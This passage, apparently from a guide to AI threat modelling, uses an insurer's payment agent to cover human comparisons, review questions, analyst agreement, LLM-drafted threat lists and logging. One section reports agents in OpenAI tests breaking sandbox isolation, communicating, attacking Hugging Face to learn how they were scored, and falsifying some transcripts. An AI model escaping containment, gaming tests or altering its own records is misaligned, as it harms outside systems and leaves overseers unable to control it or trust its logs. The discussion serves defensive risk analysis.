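People also make mistakes and can be deceived. Fraudsters were sending false invoices to accounts departments long before language models existed. If the insurer's staff already lose €300,000 a year to such fraud and a capped agent would lose €50,000, rejecting the agent because it is imperfect would leave the insurer €250,000 a year worse off. Google says that an AI system may be safer than the alternative in some contexts even if it is not fail-proof, and that people may be more biased than a well-tested system.

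Google writes that a system less accurate than people may be acceptable if its errors do minimal damage or if people cannot finish the work in time. Google also says that in other situations developers may have to show a significant improvement over people to justify using AI at all. Refusing insurance claims is arguably one of those situations, because a model repeats its mistakes and a customer cannot get a fresh opinion by asking it again.

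A comparison between the payment agent and a human clerk should include the controls on each as well as their error rates. A clerk may believe one malicious e-mail in a hundred, just as the agent does, but no sensible insurer lets a single clerk send €5 million because of an e-mail. It limits how much each employee can send, requires a second signature for large amounts, and expects clerks to report it if someone sends them forty strange messages in a week. An agent with none of these controls is worse than the clerk, even if it is slightly harder to fool. With equivalent controls, it may be better. The comparison therefore supports releasing the agent with a payment cap, but not with full access to the €5 million account.

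### A less careful rival

If a developer decides not to build or release a system, a competitor with lower standards may do so instead. The harm then happens anyway, perhaps in a worse form, and the careful developer loses money and influence it might have used to raise standards. The same argument is made about countries. CBS News reports that opponents of an AI slowdown fear restrictions on research could let China overtake the United States.

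Google applies part of this reasoning when deciding whether to release its most capable models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. When a model becomes capable enough that it could make such misuse possible, the company assesses whether the risk remaining after its defences is acceptable. It also considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case the extra risk from Google's release "is likely low".

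That can be true of a single release. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more source changes little. But suppose four companies have equally capable models. The first release raises the annual chance of a serious attack by one percentage point, and each later release raises it by only a tenth of a point. The first company cannot argue that a similar model is already available, but the other three can, so the least careful company in effect sets the standard for everyone. The framework lists other considerations, including how well the safeguards work and how severe past incidents have been, so a careless competitor does not automatically justify a release.

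Google acknowledges that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. In the older white paper, it calls for international standards to reduce the pressure on countries to advance a controversial use of technology just because others might, which could lead to a race to the bottom. A shared rule answers the objection better than one company's restraint, because a careful company no longer loses business to less careful competitors. The EU's bans have this effect within its market, but they do not bind developers that sell only elsewhere.

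The objection is much weaker when the harm falls on a company's own customers. A rival insurer's decision to give an agent control of a €5 million account does not make the same design safer for this insurer or for the injured people waiting for its payments. The rival may settle claims faster and win customers for a year or two. This insurer can compete for small claims with its capped agent, and it can adopt the rival's design if a reliable defence appears.

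## Checking a threat model and keeping it current

Before the insurer releases its capped agent, someone who did not write the threat model should review it. The people who wrote it chose the adversaries and guessed the likelihoods, so they will have trouble seeing what they left out. The reviewer can find the most common faults by asking a few questions, without repeating the original work.

| Sign of a poor threat model | Question for the team | A good answer at the insurer |
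|---|---|---|
| Adversaries without motives | What would this person gain from a success and lose from a failure? | A fraudster keeps €600 if a claim succeeds and loses €200 on average if it fails |
| Only attacks that researchers publish | How would someone do this without knowing any machine learning? | By sending an old photograph or using a photo editor |
| Harm counted only for the company | Who loses without appearing in our accounts? | Claimants whose valid claims the system refuses |
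| Likelihoods without a source | Where does this number come from, and what would change it? | A dated check of 1,000 randomly chosen paid claims |
| "Unlikely" used to close a matter | What will we do on the day it happens? | A named manager warns customers if someone steals the archive |
| No action ruled out | What must the system never do, and what stops it? | It never pays more than €2,000 without approval, and an ordinary program enforces this |

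A list of threats that would suit any company is also suspect. No Starch Press' *AI Threats* points out that a small start-up using another company's model faces very different threats from a multinational selling AI to businesses. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti say each description should fit the system, explain why the threat matters, identify the design flaw and propose a remedy. "An attacker could tamper with inputs" does none of this. The insurer could write that claimants can edit photographs before uploading them, that this costs the company €480,000 a year, and that the app should accept only photographs taken within the app.

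Stated limits can be just as vague. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack teases Google for announcing that "agent powers must have limitations". He adds that the designers of MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, don't seem to have said even that. A reviewer should ask what the actual limit is and try to exceed it.

According to Microsoft, pressure to dismiss a severe risk as unlikely is a reason to examine it more closely. Criminals will go to a lot of trouble if the reward is large, yet teams often call an attack unlikely because it would take so much effort. No Starch Press describes a gang that set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and room service, to break into guests' computers. One guest ran a mining company, and almost a year later the gang used his e-mail account to order a transfer of millions of dollars.

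### Whether analysts find the same threats

A second analyst will probably produce a different list of threats, partly because different methods lead analysts to look at different things. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* describes a test of three methods on one company's system, which uses language models to read customers' e-mails and write market reports. The researchers compared the results with OWASP's list of ten risks for language models, nine of which applied to the system.

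One method, based on STRIDE, found threats in three of the nine categories but missed prompt injection, even though the system reads e-mails from outside. The other two methods found threats in four categories each, including prompt injection. All three missed the same five categories, including supply-chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than it needs. The researchers studied only one system, and they may have understated the coverage because they assigned threats to categories cautiously.

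A longer list of threats is not necessarily better. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats. The researchers accepted 12, and the other 15 did not identify an attack scenario or a weakness. A second team, using a variant designed to produce fewer threats, documented 13, and the researchers accepted them all. Because only one team used each method, the difference may be due to the people rather than the method.

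Repeating such experiments has not settled which methods work best. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions a replication that, unlike the original study, found two methods equivalent in the quality of the threats identified. Scoring is also difficult. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) explains that in the original experiment each team's diagram had its own list of correct threats. The replication used one list for everyone but did not count the threats that teams missed, so its results cannot show how complete the teams' work was.

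These studies mainly cover which threats analysts find, and they give little indication of how closely analysts agree on ratings. Ratings are likely to vary at least as much as the threats found, since choosing a different attacker can change a vehicle-security score by up to ten points.

The insurer can measure both kinds of agreement itself by having two analysts work separately. Suppose one finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second analyst found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the analysts' discoveries are independent and all threats are equally easy to find, the 15 threats should also be about 60% of the total:

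estimated total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together the two lists contain 23 different threats, so about two are still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate is too low if both analysts miss the same threats, for example because they used a checklist that left out the supply chain.

For ratings, the insurer should allow for agreement by chance. Suppose both analysts rate 80% of threats as high and agree on 80% of them. Two people who assigned "high" at random that often would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the excess over chance with the largest excess possible:

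κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so these analysts agree much less than the 80% suggests. They should discuss each disagreement and record the reason, because one analyst may have assumed a lone claimant and the other an organised ring.

### Threat models drafted by language models

A language model can supply another list of threats with little effort. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own drafting tool, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's established threat modelling tool. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately flawed applications. An expert checked which of the 70 known flaws were covered by the threats each tool listed.

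| Application | Known flaws | Language-model tool | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Bank, without extra documents | 63 | 46 | 35 |
| Bank, best single run with extra documents | 63 | 54 | – |
| Bank, two such runs combined | 63 | 58 | – |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, while the best versions of the language-model tool covered all ten. But the score did not penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool could score well by listing almost every threat. The applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, though a model might still recognise the design.

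Language models do worse when judged against human experts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models from six tools on two systems that identify people by their bodies or faces. The threat models somewhat resembled human analysts' work, but the tools performed poorly overall and were particularly weak at finding the threats that experts found. Prompt wording mattered about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability.

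The two studies are compatible, because a tool can cover most of the flaws in a teaching application and still miss what an expert would notice in an unusual system. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports similarly mixed results from testing three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference list, but their work lacked experts' depth and reliability. Models can also struggle with the simpler job of sorting threats into STRIDE's six categories. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models and found that larger models usually did better, but not reliably enough. Newer models may have improved, since GPT-5 is more than a year old.

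The insurer could therefore run a language model several times and combine the lists, but someone still has to check them. If the model drafts 200 threats and each takes ten minutes to assess, the reviewer needs more than 33 hours. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), earlier experiments on threat analysis had not examined how to help people judge whether a listed threat is real. A reviewer should spend some of that time on what the model left out, especially harm that involves no attacker, because most of these tools look for security threats and would not list a wrongful refusal.

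### When the system under test caused the harm

An analyst can check every listed threat and still miss a false assumption. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep a model's actions away from outside systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandboxes beforehand. The agents still reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

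METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack. No outside adversary had directed the agents, so a threat model that listed only outsiders would not have covered this incident. A threat model that followed nccdavid's 2024 advice to treat the model itself as a potential attacker would have included the agents.

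Asking about incentives would also have helped, even though the agents had no use for money. They were trying to pass a test, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. A reviewer could have asked what the system would do if a task was impossible, and whether its training had rewarded cheating.

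Asking what would happen if the sandbox failed, and who would notice, would have been more useful than asking whether OpenAI had tested it. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, so the second question would not have exposed the problem. OpenAI had not applied its customer safeguards to these tests, and it was not running the monitoring it used on much of its other work. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

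OpenAI produced both results after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and METR did not check the company's report. METR's own inquiry was also limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week in July, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several earlier signs that the isolation was failing. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and gaining forbidden internet access. In early July, after agents had caused an outage, the security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and testing resumed. The leaders handling that incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Each sign was a reason to stop relying on the sandbox until someone had checked it again.

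When the insurer tests its assistant on a copy of the payment system, it will similarly assume that the copy cannot reach the bank. If that assumption is wrong, 1,000 test payments of €2,000 would cost €2 million. Testing with an account that holds only €100 would limit the loss. The threat model should list each such assumption with the evidence for it, the date of the last check and the harm if it is false.

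### When to reopen the threat model

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* describes threat modelling as continuous, but a busy team can easily postpone a review that has no date. A safer approach is to agree in advance which events will trigger a review, and to schedule a yearly review in case none of those events occurs.

| Event | What may have changed | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
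| A new tool or data source | The paths from outsiders to harmful actions | If five outside sources reach the assistant, one new dangerous tool adds five paths |
| A new model | Error rates and possible attacks | A model that reads text in photographs might obey a note on the bonnet |
| Higher stakes | The attacker's reward and the worst loss | A higher payment limit lets a fraudster keep €2,000 per success instead of €600 |
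| Cheaper attacks | Who can afford to try | Someone publishes a free program that edits damage convincingly |
| An incident | Assumptions that the team had treated as safe | A thief takes over a similar assistant at another company |

Higher stakes can make an old defence inadequate without any change to the model. If the fraudster's other costs stay the same, the larger reward cuts his break-even success rate from about 26% to

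205 / 2,200 ≈ 9%

A defence that held him to 20% would have made the fraud unprofitable before the change but not after it.

A supplier may also update a rented model without the insurer asking for it. The insurer's old test results may then no longer apply, so its contract should require notice of updates. The team needs to revisit only the threat model entries that depend on what changed, which is easier if each entry lists its assumptions.

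Staff need permission to act on an incident before they fully understand it. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The insurer could let whoever is on duty at the weekend stop automatic payments, but require a manager's approval to restart them. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to determine which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so the insurer should record a provisional change to its threat model at once.

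### What to log

The insurer can correct its estimates only if it records what happened. Microsoft recommends logging the prompts and other material a model received, what caused each action, and whether untrusted data influenced the output. For each claim, the insurer should keep the original photograph, the model's version and estimate, the rule that applied, any change staff made, and the result of any appeal.

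These records are also an asset to protect, since they contain customers' addresses and photographs. The system should not be able to alter them, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The team can misread the logs if it looks at only one number. The insurer expected staff to correct 80% of 4,000 wrongful refusals a year, or 3,200. If they correct only 1,000, the model may be making fewer wrongful refusals than expected, or staff may be approving its refusals too readily. An independent second opinion on a sample of refusals, as suggested earlier, would show which.

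Some estimates are hard to check even with good records. The insurer expected that removing the payment preview would cut successful edits from 800 to 600 a year. If it pays 190,000 claims a year, a random check of 1,000 paid claims should find about four edited photographs before the change and three after it. Even a check of 10,000 would find about 42 and 32, a difference that chance could easily produce. The insurer could learn more by also counting the edits it catches and the attempts each fraudster makes.

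For rare events, a year without an incident is weak evidence that the risk is low. The insurer would see no takeover in 95% of years if the annual chance were 5%, and in half of years if it were 50%. It should therefore also log near misses, such as e-mails containing hidden instructions and payment requests that the cap blocked. If the team expected five blocked requests a year and sees 40 in the first month, it should revisit its estimate even if no money has been lost.
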